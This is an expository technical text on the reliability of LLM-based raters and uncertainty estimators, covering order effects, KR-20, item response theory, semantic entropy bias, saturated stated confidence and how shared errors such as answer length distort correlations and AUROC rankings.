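Many raters pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each rater also compared the two answers to every task 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts went against its own majority for that task. Two single runs disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. On the 15 least stable tasks, 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and at that rate two runs would disagree about 36% of the time. The study randomised the order of the answers, so some of the changes in verdict may come from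 the order and not from the model's random sampling.

The two raters' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%). If each rater had assigned its usual mix of verdicts at random, they would have matched on about half. Cohen's kappa (κ), the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was 0.51.

Norman and colleagues reran real raters and swapped the order of the answers, using two collections of answer pairs, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Test-retest agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The order columns show how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

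| Rater | MT-Bench: test-retest | MT-Bench: order | JudgeBench: test-retest | JudgeBench: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 19% | 0.98 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 4% | 0.98 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 4% | 0.97 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11% | 0.93 | 11% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had the best test-retest figure on MT-Bench but changed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Order effects don't arise when a rater scores one answer at a time, but they matter if a study builds its scores from comparisons, such as by counting each answer's wins. Running every comparison in both orders helps to cancel them.

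### Coefficients that describe the answers

Some raters work through a checklist, giving a yes or no to each item, and the number of yeses is the score. A researcher can then compute a reliability coefficient from a single run, without any repetition. One such coefficient is KR-20, named after formula 20 in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. For K checklist items it is

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the totals)

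If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 is 0. If answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises. Cronbach's alpha extends the same calculation to items with more than two possible scores.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether KR-20 measures the rater. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each answer contained a random selection of the ten points on a checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. It got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong, and its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals.

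KR-20 was 0.522 on the rater's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts, so a rater that made no mistakes would have seemed to have a reliability of about 0.52. The figure is low because Zhu chose the points in each answer at random, so whether an answer contained one point was only weakly related to whether it contained another (the average correlation was 0.098).

The near-perfect match was partly a coincidence. In simulations where the rater made mistakes at the same rates but independently of one another, KR-20 averaged 0.470. Claude Haiku 4.5's actual mistakes tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items look more closely related and brought KR-20 back up.

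Zhu then simulated raters with the same 4.7% error rate and changed only the answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had a 50% chance of including each point, and 0.68 when that chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a rater with a 20% error rate on a more varied set of answers (0.457) as for a rater with a 10% error rate on a less varied set (0.451).

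Using KR-20 to correct a correlation can therefore produce a serious overestimate. Suppose the correct totals have a correlation of 0.50 with some other measure. If Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes are unrelated to that measure, its totals will correlate with it at about 0.46. The KR-20 correction divides this by the square root of 0.522, which gives 0.64. KR-20 would be appropriate only if the ten points were a sample from a larger set and the claim were about how well answers cover the whole set.

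### Wording effects at temperature 0

Researchers often set a rater's temperature, which controls the randomness of its sampling, to 0. In Sunkavalli's study, this removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between reruns, depending on the rater. The one rater that became fully repeatable would have an ICC of 1 over reruns, but that ICC doesn't measure any effect of the prompt's wording.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten tasks, using two raters at the default temperature. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and rater. Some of those changes may be chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs and some tasks were nearly tied.

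Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, ran seven raters at temperature 0. They made three small changes to each prompt: adding typos, adding line breaks, and replacing a few words with synonyms. They then analysed the scores with item response theory, a family of models that exam designers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each answer takes the place of a student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

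chance of a score of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

In this formula, q is the quality of the answer, b is the quality at which the rater has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and a is how sharply the scores separate better answers from worse ones. Each version of the prompt has its own a and its own set of b values, but all versions share q. If one wording makes the rater stricter, the b values for that version rise and the quality estimates do not change.

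The model estimates each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. Choi and colleagues define reliability as the variance of the estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared uncertainty. They accept values above 0.7, following a convention in psychology, and read a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, so a good rater can fall below 0.7 on a set of similar answers while a worse one can pass on a varied set. Zhu does say the approach comes closer than most to measuring the rater itself, because it varies the prompt.

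Choi and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt the threshold. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of chatbot replies, its reliability was 0.57 on a 3-point scale, which is below the threshold, and 0.95 on a 5-point scale. Since the same model gave both sets of ratings, the lower result can't show a fundamental lack of capability. All seven raters also fell below the threshold when rating whether replies were understandable, with reliabilities from 0.34 to 0.53, but that criterion allowed only two scores.

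This reliability of 0.87 also applies to an estimate that combines four versions of the prompt. A study that uses raw scores from one version needs a lower figure, roughly 0.63 according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

Zhu proposes a simpler design, in which the rater scores every answer under several paraphrases of its instructions. In one simulation, the rater gave the same scores every time under a given wording, but some wordings were stricter than others. Rerunning a single wording would have given a reliability of 1, whereas Zhu's design gave an average of 0.87, using a coefficient that, like ICC(2,1), counts differences in strictness as error. The correct reliability for a correlation would still be 1, because each wording shifted all the scores by the same amount. Wordings weaken a correlation when they raise some answers' scores relative to others, which ICC(3,1) across wordings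 detects.

### Agreement with people

Researchers often justify using an automated rater by showing that its scores agree with human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that used biased raters to compare two conditions with no real difference. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, false positives were most common when the intraclass correlation (ICC) between rater and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when the ICC was above 0.99. This is likely because reducing a rater's noise improves its agreement with people but also makes its remaining bias easier to mistake for a real effect.

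Arawjo gives an example with synthetic data. A student uses a rater that favors longer text to test whether new instructions improve an AI system's feedback. The instructions make the feedback better but shorter. The rater's scores show practically no difference, −0.08 points on a 25-point scale, although their ICC with the student's own scores is 0.83. Arawjo's software estimates and corrects the rater's bias using a small random sample of human scores, which changes the result to a gain of 1.43 points.

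Agreement with people is also the wrong figure for correcting a correlation, because it includes human errors as well as the automated rater's. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the best automated raters had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained human scorer. A second trained scorer's correlations with the first were only 0.62 to 0.77.

### Which coefficients can correct a correlation

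Researchers can use a reliability coefficient only if they estimate it from the answers in the correlation, or a random sample of them, and repeat the ratings while varying whatever they count as error in their claim.

| Coefficient | Use in correcting a correlation across answers |
|---|---|
| ICC(3,1) over reruns | Suitable for a claim about one rater with one prompt |
| ICC(3,1) over wordings or raters | Suitable for a claim that extends to other wordings or raters, if their errors are independent |
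| ICC(2,1) over wordings or raters | Suitable if different answers got different wordings or raters; otherwise usually too low |
| ICC for an average of several runs | Suitable only if the study correlates averages of that many runs |
| Choi and colleagues' reliability | Suitable only for quality estimates that combine all the prompt versions |
| KR-20 or Cronbach's alpha over checklist items | Suitable only if the claim covers a larger set of items from which these are a sample |
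| Share of identical scores, flip rate, or κ between verdicts | Unsuitable |
| Agreement with human scores | Unsuitable |

In the study of 1,000 answers, the researcher could pick 200 at random and score each once under five wordings. That takes 1,000 calls to the rater, as many as the original scoring. An ICC(3,1) from those scores would count both rerun noise and the effects of wording on particular answers as error. If the ICC were 0.60, its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.66.

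## How reliable are estimates of a model's uncertainty?

To measure a rater's reliability, a researcher has to run it additional times. If an uncertainty estimator is based on repeated samples, the researcher can often calculate its reliability from the samples already drawn, because they serve as replicates.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Suppose a researcher keeps one answer to each question, draws K more samples independently, and records the share that match it. The question's true agreement rate, p, is the share that would match with unlimited samples. If p = 0.7 and K = 10, the most likely result is 7 matches, but 5 and 9 each occur about one time in ten.

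The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, so the error variance of the observed share is p(1 − p) ÷ K. Suppose also that the true rates across questions follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with mean a ÷ (a + b). For this family,

variance of p = ab ÷ [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

average of p(1 − p) = ab ÷ [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

The average is a + b times the variance. The average error variance is therefore (a + b) ÷ K times the true variance, and the definition of reliability gives

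reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + (a + b) ÷ K) = K ÷ (K + a + b)

*Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* gives the same formula for health care providers, with yes-or-no outcomes in place of matches. The formula is also equivalent to the Spearman–Brown formula if a single sample has a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + a + b).

| Samples | Rates piled up near 0 and 1 (a = b = 0.5) | Rates spread evenly (a = b = 1) | Rates bunched near 0.9 (a = 9, b = 1) |
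|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The bunched rates have the lowest reliability even though their estimates are the most precise. With ten samples, the average error variance is 0.017 for the evenly spread rates and 0.008 for the bunched ones. But the true variance falls much further, from 0.083 to 0.008. This is another case of range restriction, which is a likely problem when a strong model answers easy questions, because the model will give nearly the same answer every time.

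The average of p(1 − p) depends only on the mean and variance of the true rates, so any distribution with the same mean and variance as the Beta distribution gives the same reliability. A researcher can therefore estimate reliability without fitting a and b. For each question, they multiply the observed share of matches by the share of mismatches and divide by K − 1. The average of these numbers estimates the error variance. Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the variance of the observed shares. In the bunched case with ten samples, this is 1 − 0.0082 ÷ 0.0164, or 0.50.

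Calculating reliability separately for each question is a mistake. If all ten samples match, the estimated error for that question is zero and its estimated reliability is exactly 1, which *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* calls unrealistic. In the bunched case, 47% of questions would get ten matches out of ten, but their true agreement rates would average 0.95.

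### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the program used to match answers makes no mistakes. Suppose it misses 10% of real matches and wrongly accepts 10% of mismatches, at random. With ten samples, reliability drops from 0.83 to 0.73 for the evenly spread rates and from 0.50 to 0.27 for the bunched ones. Random mistakes pull the observed rates toward the middle, so the rates differ less between questions, while the sampling error stays about the same size or grows.

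If the researcher estimates reliability from the program's own verdicts, the estimate will account for these random mistakes but not for mistakes that the program makes every time. For example, a program that treats "12 May" and "May 12th" as different answers will report low agreement on every question about a date, however many samples the researcher draws. Such mistakes become part of the true score, so they reduce validity without lowering the reliability estimate.

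Researchers now often use another language model to do this matching. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 groups answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the share of samples in the largest group. The paper cites earlier work in which semantic entropy gave broadly similar results on trivia questions with several different matching models. This suggests that the choice of matching model matters little for short factual answers, but it doesn't show that different models would give similar results for longer ones.

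Using the largest group also breaks the binomial assumption, because the researcher chooses the reference answer after seeing the samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the true share of each is 0.5, but the larger group in ten samples averages 0.62. If the split is 90 to 10, there is almost no bias. Nowak (2025) proves in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* that, for yes-or-no questions, this bias is greatest at an even split and shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples.

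Nowak also calculates how to divide a fixed number of calls between questions and samples per question to estimate a model's average disagreement with its own majority answer. For 10,000 calls, Nowak recommends about 63 questions with 160 samples each. This would be a poor design for estimating a correlation, because an observed correlation of 0.3 across 63 questions has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.51. A thousand questions with ten samples each would usually be better.

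Finally, the formula covers only resampling under one wording of the question, and the agreement rate may change with the wording.

### Semantic entropy from small samples

An agreement rate ignores how the mismatches are distributed. Semantic entropy counts every group of answers with the same meaning. Programs often form these groups by checking whether each of two answers implies the other, and the estimate is

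entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln share)

This formula gives the model's true semantic entropy if the shares are the true probabilities of each meaning. When researchers use the shares in a small sample instead, the result is too low on average, partly because rare meanings often don't appear in the sample. Chance also makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones, which lowers entropy even if every meaning appears. The table shows the average result from ten samples when all possible meanings are equally likely.

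| Possible meanings | True entropy | Average estimate from ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 2.18 |

Entropy estimated from ten samples can be at most 2.30, which happens when all ten have different meanings. Questions with 10 and 50 possible meanings differ by 1.61 in true entropy but by only 0.41 in the average estimate.

Studies in this area usually use ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-sample estimates with a reference based on 100 samples, using five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. It also tested a "hybrid" estimator that allows for meanings missing from the samples. This estimator relies partly on the number of meanings that appear exactly once, since a large number suggests that more meanings remain to be found.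 The paper reports mean squared errors. The table gives their square roots, which are in the same units as entropy, as ranges across the five models.

| Dataset | Standard estimator | Hybrid estimator |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.30–0.82 | 0.24–0.67 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.42–1.20 | 0.35–0.87 |
| POTATO (questions with many right answers) | 0.59–1.38 | 0.49–0.85 |
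| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.28–1.43 | 0.83–0.91 |

An error of 1.4 is large on a scale with a maximum of 2.30. The true errors may be even larger, because the 100-sample reference can also miss meanings. McCabe and colleagues note that the final estimate can instead be too high if the grouping program puts answers with the same meaning into separate groups.

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) tested estimators on 72 simulated distributions with known entropy, which avoided the problem of an imperfect reference. With ten samples, the standard estimator's typical error was between 0.33 and 0.37 when there were at most ten possible meanings, and between 0.81 and 1.39 when there were 20 to 50. Their estimator, also called SENECA, reduced these errors to 0.25–0.33 and 0.49–0.60. When there were more meanings than samples, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the most random error.

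Estimates of semantic entropy from fewer than ten samples are also very coarse. With two samples, the standard estimate can only be 0 or 0.69, because the samples either share a meaning or don't. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, measured how well semantic entropy identified wrong answers for three models on four datasets. The standard estimator's AUROC averaged 0.68 with two samples and 0.76 with five. Their Bayesian estimator, which also uses the probability the model gave to each sampled answer, averaged 0.75 with two and 0.78 with five. It needed 59% as many samples as the earlier method to reach the same AUROC.

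None of these figures is a reliability. Calculating one would require the random part of the error alone and the variance of true scores across questions.

### When bias affects a correlation

A large average error doesn't necessarily change a correlation. If the ten-sample estimate were too low by 1.3 on every question, or by the same percentage on every question, its correlation with decisiveness would not change, just as it doesn't when a rater is equally strict on every answer.

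The simulated cases show that the bias in semantic entropy varies, and it can differ even between questions with the same true entropy. Suppose a model's answers to one question have four equally likely meanings. Its answers to another have a dominant meaning with probability 0.78 and 50 rare ones that share the remaining probability equally. Both questions have a true entropy of 1.39. With ten sampled answers per question, the estimate averages 1.22 for the first and 0.68 for the second, because most of the rare meanings never appear. A researcher would conclude that the model is much more certain about the second question.

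Averaging several ten-sample estimates would reduce the random error in both figures, but the averages would still converge to 1.22 and 0.68, which reliability theory calls the true scores of a ten-sample estimator. Pooling all the samples before calculating entropy would also reduce the bias. In McCabe and colleagues' results, the typical error is far larger for biomedical questions than for some general-knowledge ones. If most of that error is bias, it will distort comparisons between the two kinds of question in a study that combines datasets.

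Correcting the bias may not change the order of the questions much. When McCabe and Huang used entropy estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models, SENECA and four older corrected estimators had average AUROCs within 0.0006 of one another, although their errors had differed widely in simulations. For 20 to 50 equally likely meanings, for example, SENECA's typical error was 0.49 and the James–Stein estimator's was 1.35. All five corrected estimators detected wrong answers better than the standard estimator did. They use the same counts from the same samples, so they probably rank most questions alike, and a correction can't recover a meaning that doesn't appear in the samples.

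### Rounded and saturated confidence

Stated confidence has a different weakness, which is that models allowed to choose any whole number from 0 to 100 use very few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

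If a model reports both 93% and 97% certainty as 95, the difference is lost. Reruns at temperature 0, the setting Dai and Wang used, won't reveal this loss. Changing the scale is a better test, and it did affect the results. Relative to its accuracy, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 5 was worst.

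Even with rounding, the six models tended to give higher numbers when their answers were right, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88 on the 0–100 scale.

Small models can state very high confidence in most of their answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions and asked each to state its confidence as a percentage. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave more than 500 answers and never stated a confidence below 50%.

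If a model reports a confidence of 100 for every answer, the correlation between its confidence and any other variable is undefined. Every score equals the average, so the numerator and denominator in the formula for *r* are both zero. Some statistics programs report an error in this case, and a carelessly written script may record the error as a correlation of 0, which looks like evidence that the two variables are unrelated.

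Even scores that only range from 99.1 to 99.3 could correlate perfectly with another measure if they contained no error and few ties. But saturated confidence scores have many ties. Suppose a model gives a confidence score of 100 to 91.7% of its answers and 80 to the rest, which are exactly the ones it is least certain about. If its true certainty follows a bell curve, the correlation between stated and true certainty is only 0.55. This loss comes entirely from giving the same score to answers that differ in true certainty, since nothing here is random and reruns would give identical scores.

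The AUROC has a similar limit. If 30% of the model's answers are wrong, including all those with a confidence of 80, the AUROC is 0.64. The seven models in Cacioli's study scored between 0.53 and 0.68. Cacioli points out that such values depend on the small minority of answers below the ceiling, and classifies all seven models' stated confidence as invalid.

Models can have some information about their own uncertainty even when their stated confidence is saturated. The seven models' average stated confidence in each question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the question's measured difficulty. Token probabilities hardly predicted stated confidence, but a near-constant score would be hard to predict from anything, so this result is weak evidence about whether the two are related.

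The test used one short prompt, temperature 0 and trivia questions, and other prompts might produce more varied answers. An attempt to replace percentages with ten verbal categories failed because the new prompt disrupted the models' answers, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. Before calculating any correlation, a researcher should at least plot the distribution of stated confidence and count the ties.

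### Noisy estimators and estimators of different things

If two estimators disagree about which answers are uncertain, one or both may be noisy, or they may be accurately measuring different things. Token probabilities have almost no rerun error, because the same model computes the same probabilities for the same text. An agreement rate or entropy computed from ten sampled answers changes with each new set of ten. Even with unlimited samples, these estimates might not agree with token probabilities, which describe only one answer.

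A hidden-state probe and agreement among samples have different true scores. When a model repeats the same mistake every time, agreement among its samples is high, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but a good probe should give the mistake a low score. The two scores can therefore conflict even if neither contains random error. A researcher can get replicates for a probe by training it again on different questions, and see how much its scores change.

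Even two estimates from the same samples can have different true scores. If ten samples fall into groups of six and four, the largest group's share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. With groups of six, one, one, one and one, the share is still 0.6 but the entropy is 1.23. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the share because it takes less computation and, according to the paper, reflects variation in meaning about as well. A researcher who cares about how many different answers the model gives would prefer the entropy.

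Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that stated confidence and agreement contain different information. They used 17 tasks to test three models that reason at length before answering. Their combined estimate is a simple average of the two scores. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

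| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technology | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

In every subject, combining two samples of each score worked better than using eight samples of either one. If the two scores were equally noisy measures of a single true score, the eight samples should have worked better. Outside mathematics, stated confidence also improved little after five samples, so random error probably wasn't what limited it.

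Correlations between estimators can also overstate their reliability. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models grade students' answers five times each and computed 14 uncertainty measures. Measures based on the same kind of evidence, such as the frequency of each grade, correlated strongly. But they all used the same five gradings, so an unusual grade would affect several measures at once. To test stability, Li and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of the answers before and after adding one more grading. Those two rankings also share most of their data, so they would agree fairly well even if every new grading were noisy.

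A proper reliability estimate compares results from the same estimator on separate samples. With ten samples per question, a researcher can compute entropy from the first five and again from the last five, then correlate the two results across questions to get the reliability of a five-sample estimate. For agreement rates, the Spearman–Brown formula converts five-sample reliability to ten-sample reliability. For entropy, the conversion is only a rough guide, so drawing 20 samples and correlating the entropies from two sets of ten is safer.

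A researcher who knows the reliabilities of two estimators can tell how much of their disagreement is due to noise. Suppose an agreement rate has a reliability of 0.83, token probabilities have a reliability of 1, and the two correlate at 0.40. If noise were the only source of disagreement, they would correlate at about 0.91, so most of the disagreement must come from differences in what they measure. If the researcher mistook 0.40 for the reliability of the agreement rate and used it to correct a correlation of 0.30 between the agreement rate and decisiveness, the result would be 0.47 instead of 0.33, the value given by the correct reliability.

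When a claim covers any capable rater, disagreement between raters counts as error. Disagreement between estimators can be treated the same way if they are interchangeable, as with two programs that group the same answers by meaning. This makes much less sense for token probabilities and semantic entropy, because they measure different things. Decisiveness might correlate strongly with one and hardly at all with the other, and averaging their disagreement into an error term would hide that difference.

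## Can errors shared by both instruments create or inflate an association?

Unrelated errors weaken a correlation, but if the same factor distorts both measurements of an answer, the errors correlate and can make the measurements correlate even when the underlying quantities don't.

The attenuation formula then needs a second term. The covariance of the observed scores is the covariance of the true scores plus the covariance of the errors. If R is an instrument's reliability, its true scores have a standard deviation √R times that of its observed scores, and its errors have one √(1 − R) times as large. Dividing the covariance by the two observed standard deviations gives

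observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rx × Ry) + error correlation × √((1 − Rx) × (1 − Ry))

Suppose tone and certainty are unrelated, both instruments have a reliability of 0.6, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5 × 0.4, so the observed correlation is 0.20. The usual correction for attenuation divides that correlation by √(0.6 × 0.6), which raises it to 0.33. The table gives other cases with the same reliabilities.

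| True correlation | Error correlation | Observed correlation | After the usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

When the two reliabilities are equal, the observed correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and the error correlation, so it is too high whenever the errors correlate more strongly than the true scores. With a true correlation of 0.6, the observed 0.56 is slightly too low, but the correction raises it to 0.93. Any positive error correlation makes the corrected value too high, because the correction scales up the contribution of the errors along with that of the true scores.

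*The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid* (Nimon, Zientek and Henson, 2012) gives an example in which the observed correlation is closer to the truth than the corrected one. The true correlation is 0.50, both reliabilities are 0.8, and the two instruments' errors correlate at 0.5. Each instrument's errors also correlate at 0.1 with the other's true scores. The observed correlation is 0.58, and the correction raises it to 0.73.

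Correlations between errors and true scores average zero over many studies, but they can arise by chance in a small one. Nimon and colleagues cite simulations in which these chance correlations had a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is 0.03 for 1,000 answers and 0.23 for 20 models. The same applies to two sets of independent errors, so the two instruments' errors can easily correlate by chance in a comparison of 20 models.

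Collecting more answers removes this effect of chance but not a real dependence between the errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for laboratory work, where a mistake in preparing a sample can shift the readings for every substance in it. The paper shows that positively correlated errors can turn a negative correlation positive, however many samples the laboratory analyzes.

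### Biases that repeat on every run

The formula above applies to errors that change from one replicate to the next. The effect of answer length on the ratings repeats on every run, so it becomes part of the rater's true score.

Suppose half the variance in each instrument's scores comes from the quality it should measure, 30% from answer length and 20% from random error. Both instruments give higher scores to longer answers, while tone and certainty are unrelated to each other and to length. The observed correlation is 0.30, all of it due to length. Rerunning either instrument would give a reliability of 0.8, because the effect of length repeats along with the real signal. Correcting for attenuation or averaging enough runs to remove the random error would raise the correlation to 0.38, further from the true value of zero.

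The extended formula still works if "true" refers to the quality itself and everything else counts as error. Each instrument then has a reliability of 0.5, the errors correlate at 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the observed correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But a researcher can't get this reliability or error correlation from reruns, because both require outside evidence about what the scores should have been.

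Length can also hide a real association when it affects both instruments. Suppose the estimator is the raw product of token probabilities, which falls as answers get longer, and the rater gives longer answers higher decisiveness scores. Length then biases the two measures in opposite directions, and biases of the same size would lower the correlation by 0.30.

### Answer length and correctness labels

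Santilli and colleagues found this problem in research that tests how well uncertainty estimates identify wrong answers. They tested eight uncertainty methods with four models on four datasets of factual questions, and changed only the correctness function, the procedure that labels an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. Of the seven functions they used, some count the words the answer shares with the reference, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some use a language model as a judge.

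Several versions of entropy use the raw product of token probabilities, which depends on length, so they can depend on length too. Other uncertainty methods also correlated with length, either positively or negatively.

Some correctness functions, such as ROUGE-L F1, also depend on answer length. ROUGE-L F1 combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, taking word order into account. The models were instructed to answer in a brief but complete sentence, whereas reference answers in such datasets are often only a word or two. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, Australia" scores 0.67 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, the second answer counts as wrong.

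Suppose half the answers are right, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The correctness function labels every wrong answer "wrong", but it also labels every long right answer "wrong". All the answers labelled "right" are then short, while two thirds of those labelled "wrong" are long. Length alone, used as an uncertainty score, would have a measured AUROC of 0.83, although its true AUROC is 0.50. Because a third of the "wrong" labels are mistakes, an estimator that doesn't respond to length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.70, and length would appear to be the better method.

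Santilli and colleagues saw much the same pattern in real data. Length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty methods under word-overlap and text-similarity scoring but ranked last under LLM judges. The proper methods also changed order, and the relative performance of the raw probability product, its length-normalised version (perplexity) and hidden-state probes varied greatly with the correctness function.

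To find out which labels to trust, they collected human judgments of 450 answers by one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to questions from three of the datasets. Four annotators judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Two kinds of LLM judge agreed best with the annotators: a larger Qwen model with a prompt, and AlignScore, a small model trained by its developers to check whether two texts are consistent. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the same order but allows extra words. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was more stable across these three functions.

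The rankings could have changed without a shared bias, because some correctness functions had such badly chosen thresholds that they gave nearly every answer the same label, which would scramble any ranking. The performance of length alone is stronger evidence of a shared bias, since it is hard to see why length would do well under one set of labels and come last under another unless the first set depended on length. However, the human check covered only short factual answers from a single small model. The paper recommends LLM judges, but only after a researcher has validated them against human judgments on the task at hand.

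### Choosing a favorable correctness function

Rankings depend on the labels, so a researcher can make a method look better by choosing labels that favor it. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this "correctness-hacking". To measure how much this could improve a method's ranking, they counted how often each of 14 methods ranked among the top three on question-answering datasets, first with an average over several LLM judges and then with the correctness function that favored that method most. The table shows five of the methods.

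| Method | In the top three: average of LLM judges | In the top three: most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| TokenSAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 6% | 6% |

Part of these increases would occur without any shared bias, because the best of many noisy results is usually better than the average one. Whatever the cause, a paper that reports only one correctness function can mislead readers, since they cannot tell from it how the method would have ranked under others.

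Answer length did fairly well here even with LLM judges, whereas in Santilli and colleagues' experiments it came last when LLMs were the judges. The two studies used different models and datasets, so both results could be right. A model that doesn't know an answer may ramble, in which case length is real evidence of an error. Or the judges may be responding to length. Either would raise the AUROC, so we can't tell from the AUROC which explanation is correct.

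Ielanskyi and colleagues also analyze the case where a correctness function always mislabels certain answers. How much this distorts an estimator's AUROC depends on how many answers the function mislabels and how differently the estimator ranks them from the rest. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore distort the AUROC by very different amounts. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia, 2026) confirmed this with human and automated labels for four language models and seven uncertainty methods. A judge's performance only roughly predicted how much its errors distorted the evaluation. The errors also tended to distort results most for the most informative methods, partly because label errors lower a high AUROC more than one already near 0.5.

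### Other ways to share an error

A study can use one language model both as the rater and as part of the estimator. Suppose the same model groups the samples for semantic entropy and marks answers against the reference, but fails to match dates written in different formats. This mistake raises the entropy of questions about dates and causes the model to mark correct answers to them wrong. High uncertainty then coincides with "wrong" labels, and the estimator looks better than it is. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they recommend LLM judges, but they expect the effect to be limited because the judges make relatively few mistakes.

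Hidden-state probes can share errors with a rater more directly, because they learn from labelled answers. If the labels come from the rater that later evaluates the probe, the probe can learn to predict the rater's mistakes and score higher for doing so. Testing the probe on new questions doesn't prevent this, since the rater will make the same kinds of mistake there too.

The two scores can also depend on the same sampled output. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model sounds less sure on questions where it is less certain. On one question, the model happens to produce a hesitant answer that matches none of its other samples. If the researcher scores the tone of that answer and also measures how many samples agree with it, the one unusual answer lowers both scores. This is a shared error if the claim is about questions, but it may be the association of interest if the claim is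 about individual answers. The researcher therefore has to decide first which of the two the claim is about.

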